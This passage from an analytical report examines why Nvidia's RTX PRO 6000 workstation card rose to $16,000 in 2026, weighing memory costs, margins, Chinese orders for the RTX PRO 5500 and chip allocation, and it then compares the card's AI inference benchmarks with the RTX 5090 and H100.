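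The last column depends on the gross margin Nvidia tries to keep. At a margin of 50%, each extra dollar of cost adds two dollars to the price. A share above 100% means Nvidia could have charged more than $16,000 before its margin exceeded 50%. At 75%, roughly Nvidia's company-wide margin, each extra dollar of cost adds four dollars to the price, and even the lowest estimate in the table would more than explain the increase. But only about a quarter of the extra money would then pay for memory, and the rest would be profit.

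The extra profit can be estimated without knowing what the card cost to make in 2025. If other costs stayed the same and memory added $2,160 to $4,200 to the cost of each card, Nvidia and its resellers together earn about $3,200 to $5,300 more per card than they did at launch. Some of that may reflect the difference between a reseller's price in 2025 and Nvidia's own price in 2026. Higher memory costs alone can't explain the price increase unless the 3 GB modules cost far more than these estimates allow.

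The timing only partly fits the memory explanation. Memory contract prices rose fastest in the first quarter of 2026, yet Nvidia still listed the card at $8,900 in May. A delay of a few months is plausible, because Nvidia was probably still selling cards with memory it had bought earlier. The $4,350 increase in June could reflect the higher memory cost plus the markup.

The August increase is harder to explain in this way. TrendForce expected memory contract prices to rise by 13% to 18% in the third quarter, which would add at most roughly $400 to $550 to the cost of each card, but Nvidia raised the price by $2,750. It may already have been charging for the cost of replacing its stock at next year's prices. Memory capacity alone also doesn't determine the price of such cards. In November, one reseller listed the 84 GB RTX PRO 5500 at $17,999, more than Nvidia asks for the 96 GB card.

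### The claim that only 8% was manufacturing cost

These estimates are far above the 8% that Gizchina attributed to manufacturing cost in June, a figure that originated in a reader's comment that cited no source. Gizchina called it "the most damning number in this story" and credited it to a cost breakdown by Tom's Hardware. The Tom's Hardware article contains no such breakdown and attributes rising card prices to the memory shortage and the AI boom.

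The reader, who used the name Zaranthos, confused an 8% rise in production cost with 8% of the price increase, and Gizchina repeated the error. The two amounts happen to be similar in dollars. If the card cost half its launch price to make, 8% of that cost is about $340, while 8% of the $4,685 increase that Gizchina discussed is $375.

Both amounts are implausibly small, at less than $4 per gigabyte of memory on the card. Even if GDDR7 cost only $6.25 per gigabyte in 2025, that would be an increase of around 60%, whereas TrendForce's forecasts put ordinary DRAM at almost four times its third-quarter 2025 price. The reader may well have been right that most of the price increase did not come from higher costs. The estimates above also support this if Nvidia passed on its costs dollar for dollar, but they put the share due to costs at several times 8%.

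### What Nvidia has said about costs and prices

Nvidia does not appear to have explained either of its two price increases for this card. The press has mostly attributed them to the memory shortage, though TweakTown called this an assumption. TechSpot wrote that people were "largely" attributing the general rise in graphics card prices to memory, but it named no one at Nvidia who had said so.

Nvidia has, however, discussed its company-wide memory costs. On 26 August 2026, two weeks after the card reached $16,000, chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory". According to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she added that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. She also announced that Nvidia would raise its prices in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which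 begins around the end of January 2027.

Kress's prepared remarks did not mention the RTX PRO 6000. The announced increases seem to concern mainly AI servers, and they can't have brought the card to $16,000, because it had already reached that price. According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, Nvidia's customers have received notice of server price increases, in some cases above 15%, because of memory costs. The workstation card's price rose 87%, almost six times that 15%. AI servers also contain large amounts of memory, so the difference needs an explanation.

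Contracts may be part of the explanation. According to the TrendForce report that Wccftech covered, memory makers had been unable to raise some prices in line with the market because their contracts fixed those prices for a whole year. Such contracts would have protected the HBM in AI servers from price increases during 2026, while the price of GDDR7 rose with the wider market. Large server customers also have more bargaining power than someone buying a single workstation card.

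Kress also acknowledged that the AI buildout was causing much of the memory shortage, and that the surge in demand driving Nvidia's growth was also tightening memory supply. Nvidia therefore pays more for memory partly because its customers want so many of its other products.

### Workstation sales and orders for memory

Nvidia used to report revenue from professional graphics separately, as Professional Visualization. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* lists this revenue as $1.32 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026, up 74% from the previous quarter and 159% from a year earlier. Nvidia credited "exceptional demand for Blackwell". The card was still selling for around $8,000 to $9,000 at the time, so a higher price cannot be the main reason for this growth. Nvidia must have sold many more professional products, although the figure doesn't show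 how many were RTX PRO 6000s.

This was the last separate figure for professional graphics. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) switched to two main categories, Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing combines the old lines for gaming, professional graphics, cars and sales to other manufacturers, as Our World in Data (2026) confirmed by comparing quarters that Nvidia had reported both ways. In the January quarter, professional graphics made up 23% of that total and gaming 64%.

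| Quarter ending | Edge Computing revenue | Company revenue | Gross margin | Supply commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $5.8 billion | $68.1 billion | 75.0% | $95 billion |
| April 2026 | $6.4 billion | $81.6 billion | about 75% | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $7.2 billion | $96.2 billion | 75.0% | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $8.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $390 billion |

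The Edge Computing figures up to July come from Nvidia's revenue slides. Blackwood (2026) calculated the October figure in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* by subtracting Data Center revenue from the total.

Workstations seem to have driven much of the growth in Edge Computing revenue. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA moves gaming revenue into new Edge Computing segment* reported strong demand for them in the April quarter, when higher memory prices were already hurting consumer PC sales. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* cites the same two factors for the July quarter, when Edge Computing revenue rose 13%.

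From June onward, revenue could grow because Nvidia sold more cards, charged more for each, or both, so these numbers don't prove that buyers accepted the higher price. Selling the same number of cards at $13,250 instead of $8,900 would raise revenue from them by 49%. Nvidia doesn't publish the unit sales needed to separate the two effects. The figures do make a collapse in workstation sales unlikely, at least up to July.

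They are also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's remark, in the same month, that the RTX PRO 6000 had disappointed memory makers. Both accounts may be correct, because sales can be strong for Nvidia's workstation business and still require less GDDR7 than Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had planned for. Nvidia's statement also covers every Blackwell workstation product, while TrendForce was referring only to the RTX PRO 6000.

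Nvidia secures components through supply commitments, which are orders and other promises to suppliers that it has not yet paid for. These more than doubled in the July quarter, from $119 billion to $279 billion, and Kress said the increase was mainly for memory (quoted in Jon Peddie Research, 2026). The new total was larger than Nvidia's revenue for all of fiscal 2026, $215.9 billion. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the commitments had reached $390 billion by late October.

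Most of this memory is presumably for data-center products. On the August call, Kress linked the commitments to Vera Rubin, the generation of AI systems that Nvidia began shipping that month. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of the total is GDDR7 or whether it has fixed the prices. Large advance orders could protect the workstation card from further cost increases. They also take up factory capacity that memory makers could otherwise use for GDDR7, including the GDDR7 that Nvidia needs.

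### Why the company's margin does not give the profit on one card

Nvidia's gross margin stayed close to 75% through October 2026, slightly above the 73.4% of a year earlier. That seems to be evidence against dollar-for-dollar pass-through of memory costs, but Nvidia's product mix also helped keep the margin up. Nvidia attributed the July quarter's year-over-year improvement to Blackwell Ultra, a newer version of its data-center chips. Components bought at older prices may also have delayed the effect of the shortage.

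Kress had already warned in November 2025 that input costs were rising, and said Nvidia would try to keep its margin in the mid-seventies. By August 2026 Kress no longer expected to do so. The new forecast was 74% for the October quarter, a low of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, and 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, once the price increases had taken effect. Nvidia then reported 74.8% for the October quarter, above its forecast. If the margin falls to 71.5% this quarter, on forecast revenue of $130 billion, the drop of about three points will amount to roughly $4 billion.

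The forecast also gives a rough idea of how much Nvidia raises prices when its costs rise. Suppose a server sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a 75% margin. If Nvidia raises the price by 15%, the figure in Futurum's report, and its margin falls to 72.5%, the server must now cost about $31.60 to make. The price has risen by $15 and the cost by $6.60, so Nvidia charges about $2.30 more for each extra dollar of cost. That more than covers the added cost, but Nvidia would have to charge $4 more per dollar to keep its 75% margin.

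At the same markup, the two estimates without a premium for 3 GB modules would explain between 66% and 86% of the RTX PRO 6000's price increase. This is only a guess, because the 15% applies to only some customers and servers, and Nvidia may set workstation prices differently.

Nvidia's gross margin can't show whether the company is earning more on each card, because Data Center products bring in 93% of its revenue. Suppose Nvidia sold 50,000 RTX PRO 6000s in the October quarter (an invented number) and earned $5,000 more on each than it had in 2025. The extra profit would be $250 million, a large sum for a workstation business that took in $1.32 billion in the January quarter. But it would raise the company's gross margin by about 0.05 percentage points, less than the rounding in its published results.

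## Demand for the chip and how Nvidia shares it out

Chinese technology companies have reportedly ordered more than six million units of the RTX PRO 5500 at about $11,400 each. The card has the same GB202 chip as the RTX PRO 6000 and nearly as much memory. Nvidia can apparently make no more than half the number ordered in 2027. While those orders remain unfilled, Nvidia has little reason to sell an RTX PRO 6000 for less than about $12,000, even if the card costs far less to make. This helps explain why the price has stayed high since the summer. It explains the August increase less well, because that came two months before anyone reported the orders.

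### What else Nvidia can do with a GB202

Once Nvidia has put a chip and its memory into one card, it cannot sell them in another. Economists call the value of the best alternative a seller gives up the opportunity cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a card costs $4,000 to make and an American buyer offers $9,000 for it, while a buyer abroad would pay $11,000 for a card made from the same parts. Nvidia would make a $5,000 profit on the American sale but give up a $7,000 profit abroad. It should therefore refuse any American offer below $11,000, even a profitable one.

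This price floor exists only when parts are scarce. If Nvidia could make enough cards for both buyers, it could accept both offers, and only the production cost would limit how low it could set the price.

Nvidia uses the GB202 chip in at least five cards. TechRadar lists how many of the full chip's 192 multiprocessors are enabled in each.

| Card | Multiprocessors switched on | Memory | Main market |
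|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 188 | 96 GB | Workstations |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 170 | 84 GB | Rack-mounted workstations |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 32 GB | Gaming |
| RTX 6000D | 156 | 84 GB | China only, now discontinued |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 110 | 48 or 72 GB | Workstations |

The differences arise partly because chips come out of the factory with defects. A GB202 with 175 working multiprocessors can go into an RTX 5090 or an RTX PRO 5500, but not into an RTX PRO 6000, which needs 188. One with 190 can go into any of the five cards, because Nvidia can switch off the extra multiprocessors. Orders for the RTX PRO 5500 therefore reduce the supply of chips for the RTX PRO 6000 only if Nvidia fills some of them with chips that have at least 188 working multiprocessors. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips meet each card's requirement.

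The RTX PRO 5500 and RTX PRO 6000 compete more directly for memory, because both use 3 GB modules. The RTX PRO 5500 has 28 of them, according to TechRadar, and the RTX PRO 6000 has 32. The RTX 5090 uses 2 GB modules, so building fewer of those cards doesn't directly free any memory for the professional ones.

The 72 GB version of the RTX PRO 5000 also has a lot of memory but is much slower. Nvidia lists its AI performance as 2,064 trillion operations a second, about half the 4,000 trillion it lists for the RTX PRO 6000. The RTX PRO 5000 can use chips with far more defects, so it probably competes with the faster cards more for memory than for chips.

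### The RTX PRO 5500 and the export rules

Nvidia introduced the RTX PRO 5500 in mid-September 2026 with a product page and, as far as Lilly was aware, no press release. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* presented it as a version of the gaming card with more memory for AI work. It is intended for rack-mounted workstations with air or liquid cooling, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). Users can also divide it into two 42 GB parts so that two programs can share the card without interfering with each other.

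Its memory bandwidth is 1,398 GB/s, compared with 1,792 GB/s for the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090. Nvidia's partner PNY lists a 416-bit memory connection, but Lilly suspected a typo for 448 bits. Lilly is probably right, because 28 modules in pairs need 14 memory controllers of 32 bits each, which makes 448. Either way, the card doesn't need all 16 of the chip's controllers, so Nvidia can use some chips that have a faulty controller and couldn't go into an RTX 5090 or an RTX PRO 6000.

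The lower bandwidth probably has more to do with US export rules. When the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, news reports put the new limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 GB/s, just above the RTX PRO 5500's. The rules also limit computing performance, and coverage of the RTX PRO 5500 doesn't explain how a card with as many cores as an RTX 5090 complies. The RTX PRO 6000 is well above the bandwidth limit, so Chinese demand affects its price mainly through competition for chips and memory, not through Chinese companies buying the card itself.

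More powerful chips are difficult or impossible for Chinese companies to buy legally. The rules bar sales of the B300, a data-center chip from the Blackwell generation, and the US government reviews exports of the older H200 case by case. H200s are made in Taiwan, but Nvidia must send them to the United States for a security review and pay a 25% tariff when they arrive, according to a November letter from two members of Congress published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Nvidia then needs an export license to send them on to China. The RTX PRO 5500 does not face the same restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

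In June 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were worried about Chinese companies obtaining banned chips through subsidiaries abroad, and that new guidance had tightened the rules to try to stop this. If the guidance worked, it may have increased demand for cards that Chinese companies can buy openly.

No rule change since then appears to have stopped sales of the RTX PRO 5500. In mid-November, a US representative called for tighter controls before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026). The two members of Congress who wrote the letter also began an investigation, but it concerns licensed exports such as the H200.

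A ban on the RTX PRO 5500 would give Nvidia more chips and memory for its other cards and less reason to keep the price of the RTX PRO 6000 high. Looser rules could have a similar effect, because Chinese companies would presumably prefer data-center chips if they could get them.

### Six million orders

Reuters reported on 20 October 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance had ordered over three million of the cards at about $11,400 each (republished by BNN Bloomberg as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. Nvidia had indicated that it could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and had warned customers that it couldn't guarantee their orders.

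*Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies want the cards mainly for inference. The companies also have few alternatives in China. Radar Digital notes that Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, face manufacturing limits and have trouble obtaining advanced components.

Reuters relied on three anonymous sources. Two of them gave the price and the order totals. The estimate of three million cards and the claim that Nvidia's partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested each came from only one source.

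Those last two figures don't fit together well. Three million cards, if all sold to China, would fill half of the orders, but 5% to 10% of six million is only 300,000 to 600,000. Nvidia may plan to make far fewer than three million or to send most of them elsewhere. The 5% to 10% may also have applied only to some partners.

Later reports support the lower range. On 4 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* summarized a Bloomberg report that Chinese customers would receive tens of thousands of cards over the next few months. Radar Digital's summary of the same report gives thousands of cards by December, tens of thousands in February, and one large buyer's internal projection of 700,000 by the end of 2027, about 12% of the orders. Nvidia did not confirm any of these numbers.

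Even 700,000 cards at $11,400 each would bring in about $8 billion, compared with an annual rate of $5.3 billion for Nvidia's professional graphics revenue in the January 2026 quarter. They would also need 19.6 million memory modules, enough for more than 600,000 RTX PRO 6000s.

The total of six million probably overstates what Chinese companies need. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times as many cards as it wants. It may also place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the rest once one delivers. If every customer had multiplied its order by ten, real demand would be only about 600,000 cards. There is no evidence that they went that far, but Nvidia cannot count on the $70 billion.

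Tanshun Technology, which is listed in Shenzhen, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026). Tanshun warned investors that shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery. A stock exchange filing is stronger evidence than an anonymous estimate, because a listed company can be penalised for misleading investors. But Tanshun's order is only about 0.3% of the reported total.

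Nvidia may not want to make many more of these cards, because it could use the same factory capacity for data-center chips, each of which can earn it far more than a workstation card. Stan reported that two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, for its new Rubin data-center platform from 2027.

### The card that Chinese companies did not want

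Demand for a similar card had been weak a year earlier. In mid-2025, Nvidia released the RTX 6000D, which it had also slowed down to meet the export rules. Chinese companies bought few of them because they considered the card too expensive for its performance, according to Kwon. Stan's explanation is that they hoped the US government would soon allow sales of more powerful chips.

The RTX PRO 5500 is not much better than the RTX 6000D. It has the same 84 GB of memory and 9% more multiprocessors, and Kwon describes the performance of the two cards as similar. The main change was that Chinese companies had fewer alternatives. The restrictions remained, computing capacity stayed scarce, and hope of getting better chips faded. Nvidia stopped making the RTX 6000D, and that card's price in China then reportedly doubled.

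This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that scarcity can raise the price of a GB202 card. Memory prices also rose over the same period, which could explain part of the doubling. But higher costs don't explain why companies that had rejected one card at its original price ordered millions of a similar one a year later.

### What a price of $11,400 implies

Nvidia is unlikely to offer hundreds of thousands of cards at a loss, so an RTX PRO 5500 presumably costs less than $11,400 to make. The RTX PRO 6000 has the same chip and 12 GB more memory. At about $29 to $50 per gigabyte, based on the earlier estimates of memory costs, the extra memory adds $350 to $600. The RTX PRO 6000 therefore costs less than about $12,000 to make, so a price of $16,000 leaves about $4,000 or more for Nvidia and its sellers.

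The production cost is probably much lower. If Nvidia earns a 50% gross margin on the Chinese orders, the RTX PRO 5500 costs $5,700 to make and the RTX PRO 6000 around $6,000 to $6,300. The Chinese price is also mostly for cards that Nvidia will deliver in 2027, when it expects memory to cost even more. Nvidia has not guaranteed the orders, so it could still change the price before then.

The RTX PRO 5500's price of $11,400 also gives a rough idea of the opportunity cost of making an RTX PRO 6000. If chips are the scarcest part, each RTX PRO 6000 that Nvidia makes means one fewer RTX PRO 5500. To earn the same profit, Nvidia would need to charge $11,400 plus the cost of the extra memory, or roughly $11,700 to $12,000. If 3 GB memory modules are the scarcest part, every seven RTX PRO 6000s mean eight fewer RTX PRO 5500s, because they use the same number of modules. Those eight cards would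 sell for $91,200, so each RTX PRO 6000 would have to bring in about $13,000, or a little less because Nvidia needs only seven chips and circuit boards instead of eight.

Both results are well above the $8,565 that Connection asked in 2025 and well below $16,000. The Chinese orders could justify a price of $12,000 or $13,000, but they don't explain the last $3,000 or $4,000. Part of that gap could be the usual difference between bulk and single-card prices. Nvidia could probably also have charged Chinese customers more, since they wanted far more cards than it could make. In that case, the opportunity cost would be higher than these estimates.

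It is also possible to compare how much each card brings in per gigabyte of memory.

| Card and price | Price per card | Price per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, launch price | $1,999 | $62 |
| RTX 5090, cheapest at Newegg, November 2026 | $6,599 | $206 |
| RTX PRO 5500, Chinese bulk orders | $11,400 | $136 |
| RTX PRO 5500, US reseller's listing | $17,999 | $214 |
| RTX PRO 6000, Connection, 2025 | $8,565 | $89 |
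| RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's marketplace, August 2026 | $16,000 | $167 |

At $16,000, the RTX PRO 6000 brings in more per chip and per gigabyte than the Chinese orders do, so Nvidia should prefer to sell as many as it can at that price before using the remaining parts for China. At the 2025 price, selling to China would have brought in more on both measures.

TechRadar calls the $17,999 listing the card's MSRP, but it comes from a reseller, SHI Government Solutions, not from Nvidia. Production costs can hardly explain why the listed price is higher than Nvidia's price for the RTX PRO 6000. It may be a starting point for negotiations with public agencies, in which case few customers would pay the full amount.

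### The disappearance of the RTX 5090

The RTX 5090 became scarce in American online shops in September 2026, around the time the RTX PRO 5500 appeared. Both cards need a GB202 chip with at least 170 working multiprocessors. TechRadar concluded that Nvidia had little commercial reason to put one into a gaming card.

The calculation supports this if chips are the bottleneck. The RTX PRO 5500 sells for $4,800 more than the cheapest RTX 5090 did in November, and its extra 52 GB of memory costs Nvidia about $1,500 to $2,600, at $29 to $50 per gigabyte. The RTX PRO 5500's advantage is larger if shops and board makers, rather than Nvidia, keep most of the increase in the RTX 5090's price. But if memory is the bottleneck, the RTX 5090 is more attractive than TechRadar suggests, because it sold for more per gigabyte in November.

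The claim that Nvidia had deliberately moved its chips to professional cards began with two anonymous social media accounts, whose posts TechRadar later described. On 10 October, MEGAsizeGPU wrote that "all future GB202 supplies are RTX Pro exclusive". Another account, hongxing2020, shared what it said was a factory notice that Nvidia would stop making every version of the RTX 5090, including those for China. Neither post is strong evidence, because outsiders can't check who wrote them or whether the notice is genuine, although leakers sometimes have real contacts in factories.

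Nvidia denied the broader claim on 16 October. Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president, said in Taipei that the RTX 5090 had "definitely not been discontinued", but acknowledged that supply was limited. Fisher was speaking on the record and would know whether Nvidia had ended production, but Nvidia has an interest in reassuring gamers and the companies that make its cards. Nvidia has not said how it divides GB202 chips between the RTX 5090 and its other cards.

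Ten days later, the German overclocker der8auer described the experience of a company that builds RTX 5090s. Nvidia had never told the company that the card was being discontinued, but the company could no longer order the kit of one GB202 and 32 GB of memory that it needed for each card. During earlier shortages it had been able to place orders for later delivery, but now it couldn't do that either. This is better evidence than the leaks because it comes from a company that buys the parts, and because der8auer is well known and has a reputation to lose. Still, it is one anonymous company's account, and Nvidia may have treated other companies differently.

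Fisher's denial and the board maker's account can both be true, because Nvidia could keep the RTX 5090 in its range while supplying very few chips for it. TechRadar's Darren Allan had predicted on 12 October that there would be no announcement and that stock would dwindle to almost nothing.

Newegg's 21 models in mid-November make a complete halt less likely but don't rule it out, because the cards could have come from kits Nvidia had delivered weeks earlier. The fall in prices at the end of November is harder to reconcile with a permanent end to supply, because shops that expected no more cards would have had little reason to lower their prices.

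Strong demand could also have caused the shortage in shops, even if Nvidia didn't change how it used its chips. In one headline, TechRadar mentioned reports that AI server builders were buying RTX 5090s by the pallet, but warned that the photos behind the story might be AI-generated. The board maker's difficulty in ordering parts suggests a supply problem, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia lacked chips or memory, or preferred to use them elsewhere.

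If Nvidia put more chips into professional cards, it would not necessarily make more RTX PRO 6000s, because a chip with 170 to 187 working multiprocessors has too few for that card. Most of the chips taken from the RTX 5090 would probably go into RTX PRO 5500s, which would compete with the RTX PRO 6000 for 3 GB memory modules.

### Whether the orders can explain the August increase

Nvidia raised the RTX PRO 6000's price to $13,250 in June and later, by a smaller amount, to $16,000. The second increase came about a month before the RTX PRO 5500 appeared and more than two months before Reuters reported the Chinese orders. Samples of the new card were not due until December, and commercial deliveries were to start in the first quarter of 2027. Cards for China so could not have used many parts by August, unless Nvidia was already setting chips and memory aside.

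Nvidia may have known about the demand before the press did. It must have started work on the RTX PRO 5500 well before September, and may have discussed the card with large customers then. If the reported doubling of the RTX 6000D's price happened before August, it would have been another sign of demand. But no report gives the dates of the first orders or connects them with Nvidia's pricing decision. TrendForce also said in July that the RTX PRO 6000 had not produced the expected demand for GDDR7, which makes an acute shortage that summer less likely.

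Nvidia does not seem to have raised the card's price again in the weeks after Reuters reported the Chinese orders. This would be expected if the orders made sales below about $12,000 or $13,000 unattractive, since the card was already priced at $16,000.

The RTX 5090 fits the timing better. Its price rose by about 30% between early September and mid-November, while Nvidia was preparing the first deliveries of the RTX PRO 5500. But the price had already more than doubled by June, so the RTX PRO 5500 cannot have caused most of the increase.

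## What the card does in AI tests and what that work costs

At $16,000, one RTX PRO 6000 costs less than the three or four RTX 5090s that could replace it for AI models that need most of its 96 GB of memory. In 2025, three RTX 5090s were slightly cheaper than one RTX PRO 6000. For models that fit on one or two RTX 5090s, the gaming card gave more speed for the money before the price increase, and it still does. Nvidia's H100, an older data-center card, may now be cheaper for models that need eight cards.

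### How memory bandwidth limits speed

Inference has two stages, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, call prefill and decode. During prefill, the card processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed depends mainly on how fast it can do arithmetic. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each token it has to read all the parameters that the model uses, and the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for them. For a single user, the speed therefore cannot exceed:

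tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX PRO 6000 reads memory at 1,792 GB/s. That speed limits a 70-billion-parameter model to about 26 tokens a second at 8 bits (70 GB) and 51 at 4 bits (35 GB), and faster arithmetic would not raise either limit.

Actual speeds are lower, partly because the card also reads the stored keys and values of the conversation. When the 8-bit model and a long conversation fill the card, it reads 96 GB for every token, and the limit falls to just under 19 tokens per second.

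In *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)*, the hosting company Pulsed Media measured 34 tokens a second, faster than most people read, for one user of Llama 3.3 70B in a format that averages nearly 5 bits per parameter. The model takes about 42 GB in that format, so the card's memory bandwidth limits it to around 42 tokens a second. The card reached roughly 80% of that limit.

Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token, according to Patel and Singh. At 8 bits per parameter, using fewer parameters raises the RTX PRO 6000's limit from 38 tokens a second to 139. The model still needs about 47 GB of memory, because it may use any expert for the next token.

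Pulsed Media measured 252 tokens a second with Qwen3 30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. This is seven times the speed of Llama 70B but only about a fifth of the theoretical limit of roughly 1,200 at 4 bits. When the card reads so little data per token, other steps, such as starting each calculation, take up most of the time.

Serving several users at once also makes better use of the bandwidth, because the card can read a parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token. Suppose ten people use the 8-bit model with 70 billion parameters, each with a 4,000-token conversation that takes 1.3 GB. To write one token for each person, the card reads 70 GB of parameters and 13 GB of conversations. It can do this 21.6 times a second, so each person gets 21.6 tokens a second and the card produces 216 in total. One person alone would get at most 25. The gain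 shrinks as conversations grow, because the card must read each one separately. With enough users, the card's arithmetic speed becomes the limit instead of its bandwidth.

### Tests against the RTX 5090

The RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090 have the same memory bandwidth, so a single user should get about the same speed from either if the model fits in 32 GB. Tests mostly confirm this. A rental company's comparison, *RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell vs RTX 5090*, found an average difference of less than 10% across nine language models. On one 30-billion-parameter coding model, the RTX PRO 6000 was slower, at 157 tokens a second against the RTX 5090's 186. HackerNoon, however, put the Server Edition 15% to 20% ahead of the RTX 5090 on models that fit on both.

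Software alone can cause differences of this size. Joshua8 AI's *vLLM v0.16.0 Delivers Up to 20% Higher Throughput on Blackwell GPUs* compared two versions of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On the RTX PRO 6000, the newer version was 20% faster at handling 128 simultaneous requests to a 4-bit mixture-of-experts model. It reached almost 7,900 tokens a second, or about 62 per request.

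The card's extra memory can help a busy server run models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Joshua8 AI concluded from another test, with a model of 8 billion parameters, that the extra memory matters only for models with 70 billion or more, which is reasonable advice for a single user. Trifonov (2025), in *RTX 4090 vs RTX 5090 vs RTX PRO 6000*, sent each machine up to 400 requests at once, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. With a 4-bit version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, the RTX PRO 6000 processed 8,425 tokens a second and the RTX 5090 processed 4,570. The RTX PRO 6000 has only 11% more cores, so the RTX 5090 probably ran out of working memory and had to make more requests wait.

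CloudRift, which rents out graphics cards, published the test, and another hosting company sponsored it. The speeds also appear to include the prompts, which a card processes much faster than it writes answers. Trifonov published a log from a machine running two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each on two cards, which wrote 1,223 tokens per second and processed 2,444 in total. The reported speed for one copy on two RTX 5090s is 1,230, about half of that total, which is one copy's share with prompts included. In the same log, the first token of an answer took an average of 158 seconds to arrive, so these results are for a server under extreme load and are little help in judging how it would feel to use one.

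Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s*, reported a smaller, single-user test in which someone on the social network X ran MiniMax M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 230 billion parameters. At roughly 3 bits per parameter, the model just fits on one RTX PRO 6000. That card generated 118.7 tokens a second, and four RTX 5090s generated 120.5. The software probably put different layers of the model on different RTX 5090s. Each token then has to pass through the cards in turn, so four cards provide four times the memory of one but hardly any extra speed for a single user.

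The next table divides each card's price by its speed in these tests. For the RTX 5090, it uses $2,750 for 2025, which TweakTown's *It's official, high-end gamers* gives as typical for much of the year, and $6,599 for 2026, which Tom's Hardware found at Newegg in November. For the RTX PRO 6000, it uses $8,565 for 2025 and $16,000 for 2026. *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)* (Peterson, 2026) still gave the $16,000 price on 9 November.

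| Model and load | Cards | Tokens a second | Price per token a second, 2025 | Price per token a second, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, hundreds of requests | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 8,425 | $1.02 | $1.90 |
| | 1 RTX 5090 | 4,570 | $0.60 | $1.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hundreds of requests | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 1,031 | $8.31 | $15.52 |
| | 2 RTX 5090s | 1,230 | $4.47 | $10.73 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, hundreds of requests | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 3,169 | $2.70 | $5.05 |
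| | 4 RTX 5090s | 4,622 | $2.38 | $5.71 |
| MiniMax M2.7, one user | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 118.7 | $72 | $135 |
| | 4 RTX 5090s | 120.5 | $91 | $219 |

The RTX 5090 was the better value for the first two models in 2025 and still was in late 2026. For GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four RTX 5090s used to provide slightly more speed per dollar, but now the RTX PRO 6000 does. This changed because the RTX 5090's price rose by 140%, compared with 87% for the RTX PRO 6000. If the RTX 5090 still cost $2,750, it would be the better value in all four tests.

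The table favors the RTX 5090s because it leaves out the rest of the computer. Four of them need a machine with enough slots and up to 2,300 W for the cards alone, more than an ordinary American wall socket can supply. The RTX PRO 6000 needs up to 600 W. These are rated maximums, and the four cards would probably use much less when they work one at a time.

A second card doesn't always help a busy server either. In a test reported in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), one RTX 5090 using Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, went from 889 tokens a second with 16 simultaneous users to 1,683 with 64. Two RTX 5090s reached only 1,492 with 64 users. Buyers should also check the number format before comparing speeds or running costs. In the same paper, a model with 8 billion parameters serving eight users with long documents used 239 watt-hours per million tokens at 4 bits and 403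 at 16 bits on the same card.

### Tests against the H100

The H100 has 80 GB of HBM with 3,350 GB/s of bandwidth, so for a single user it should be almost twice as fast as the RTX PRO 6000 when running the same model in the same format. With many users, the difference depends more on how fast each card does arithmetic and how many conversations fit in its memory.

CloudRift published another comparison in November 2025, *RTX PRO 6000 vs H100, H200, and L40S* (Trifonov, 2025). It again used 1,000-token prompts and answers, with at least 256 requests at a time in most runs. With GLM-4.5-Air at 4 bits, one RTX PRO 6000 processed 3,140 tokens a second, compared with 2,987 for one H100.

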